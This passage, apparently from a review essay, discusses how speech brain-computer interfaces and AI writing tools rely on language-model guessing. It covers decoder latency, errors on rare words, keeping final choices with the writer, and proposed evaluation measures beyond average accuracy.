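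These listeners were doing some of the guessing that the language model would otherwise do. Someone who hears an unclear "sculler" may well guess "scholar" too, but they know that the word was unclear and can ask. The unclear voice may be the better choice for a joke among friends, but it plainly isn't for a medicine dose.

Direct synthesis also weakens the earlier argument that letting speakers adjust their wording as they talk would require more prediction. Harrell hears this voice after about a fortieth of a second, roughly the delay people have in hearing themselves, and the system doesn't predict words. He can therefore change his wording mid-sentence, but he can't review it first, because everyone else hears each sound as soon as he does. *Full‐Stack Architectures for Intelligent Brain‐Computer Interfaces*, a review, reports that the system stayed quiet when he coughed or other people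 talked, but that its long-term usefulness is unproven.

Littlejohn, Cho and colleagues (2025) took a middle course with a decoder that produces text and voice together while a woman with paralysis silently attempts a sentence. He and colleagues report 47.5 words a minute with a vocabulary of 1,024 words, and a delay of 1.12 seconds between the start of an attempt and the first sound. Popular Science's *Brain implant helps woman with paralysis speak with her own voice again* gives the delay as under 80 milliseconds, but that seems to be the length of recording the decoder processes at a time.

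This type of decoder predicts each piece of output partly from the pieces before it, so it performs some of the functions of a language model internally. The sentences in the main test had appeared an average of about seven times each in the training data, so it is hard to know how well the system would work on new sentences. It produces output much sooner than a system that waits for a finished sentence, but it gives the speaker less freedom than Wairagkar and colleagues' system.

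### Keeping the choice with the writer

Writers interviewed for *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (2025) felt that a text was less their own when AI inserted or overwrote words directly. They preferred optional suggestions and wanted the final say. One wanted to switch off particular corrections, such as those for comma splices, because breaking the rules on purpose was part of that writer's voice. Such a switch has few drawbacks, though to use it writers have to know which of their habits the software is removing.

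A tool could also ask questions instead of suggesting text. If someone types "my landlord was unreasonable", it could ask "What did he do?", and the writer would then have to supply the facts and the words. Answering takes more effort than tapping a suggestion, and usually wouldn't be worth the effort for someone typing five words a minute. Questions can also steer the writer, since "What did he do?" is likely to lead to a complaint about one person, and "What does the lease say?" to a letter about the lease.

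There is little direct evidence on whether questions work better than phrases. The nearest test is probably *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), in which 176 people wrote an email unaided, a proposal with ordinary AI suggestions, and a cover letter with coaching from AI personas. Their sense of ownership was about 0.85 to 1 point lower (out of 7) in both AI tasks than in the unaided one, so coaching did not prevent the drop. But each task used a different document, so the drop may have occurred because people feel less attached to a proposal, for example, than to an email.

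The comparison of writing styles is more reliable, because only half of the participants received suggestions matched to samples of their own writing. Matching raised their sense of ownership by 0.43 points, even though it also increased the share of AI text in what they wrote by 5 percentage points. The paper recommends showing writers where words came from as they decide whether to accept them, but the experiment didn't test this separately.

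Tracked changes let writers decide on every edit. After a heavy revision, though, many would probably click "accept all", since writers in Röttger and colleagues' study left most AI paragraphs untouched. A better tool might apply spelling corrections immediately but require the writer's approval for any edit to a negation, a number or a word such as "perhaps". The writer would then make a few decisions instead of dozens.

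A keyboard could also deliberately vary its suggestions. After "I am feeling", it could offer "good", "tired" and "wistful" instead of "good", "great" and "fine". The writer would have to read more varied options, and the average suggestion would be less likely to be the right one. Using two chatbots with different roles may have kept ideas varied in Kumar and colleagues' experiment, but the people Arnold tested tended to reject unusual phrases. Varied suggestions can also push people in a chosen direction, as the counter-stereotypical ones did in Baumler and Daumé's stories, so a developer still has to decide which alternatives to offer.

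### What to measure besides average accuracy

A developer who measured only average accuracy would consider many of these designs a waste of time. Khajehnejad and colleagues want researchers to also evaluate speech BCIs on uncertainty, delay, usability and protection against unintended decoding. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* separates the quality of the output from its robustness, efficiency and the credibility of the evidence for it. The problems with priors suggest some more specific tests.

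A decoder's overall accuracy can rise even as it makes more errors on rare words. Suppose 2% of the words a person says are rare, and a decoder gets 99% of common words and 80% of rare ones right. Its overall accuracy is 98.6%. If an update raises accuracy on common words to 99.5% but lowers it on rare words to 60%, overall accuracy rises to 98.7% even though errors on rare words have doubled. Researchers could easily report results for common and rare words separately in prompted tests, where they know the intended words. These tests should include names and dialect words that the decoder's vocabulary lacks.

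They could also score how badly each error changes the meaning. People could compare the intended and decoded sentences and judge whether a listener would act differently, and whether the listener would notice the error. Harrell's sentence about "the premium waters for the anna doll" would score poorly on accuracy but is unlikely to mislead anyone. Decoding "I do want it" as "I don't want it" gets one word wrong and could decide someone's treatment.

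In free conversation only the speaker can make this judgement. Harrell's system got its "one word wrong" button on day 303 because he asked for it. Another button could let him mark errors that changed the meaning, which would take him about a second each time.

Researchers could test how a decoder handles noise by weakening a real signal in steps and recording the output at each one, which would show more than an all-or-nothing test. As the signal faded, a safe decoder would produce more blanks or gibberish, while a dangerous one would keep producing fluent sentences that were less and less often right. *What Are We Actually Decoding?* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a similar check on MEG recordings. Pooling evidence across a sentence raised accuracy from 44% to 52%, and this gain vanished when the researchers weakened the signal, which suggests that the added context supplemented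 the brain recording and did not replace it.

Researchers could time how long a speaker takes to produce a sentence they accept, including time spent on corrections, and report the times for sentences with a rare word separately. If "my brother was a scholar" takes four seconds and "my brother was a sculler" takes fifty, the speaker can say either, but will probably say the second less often.
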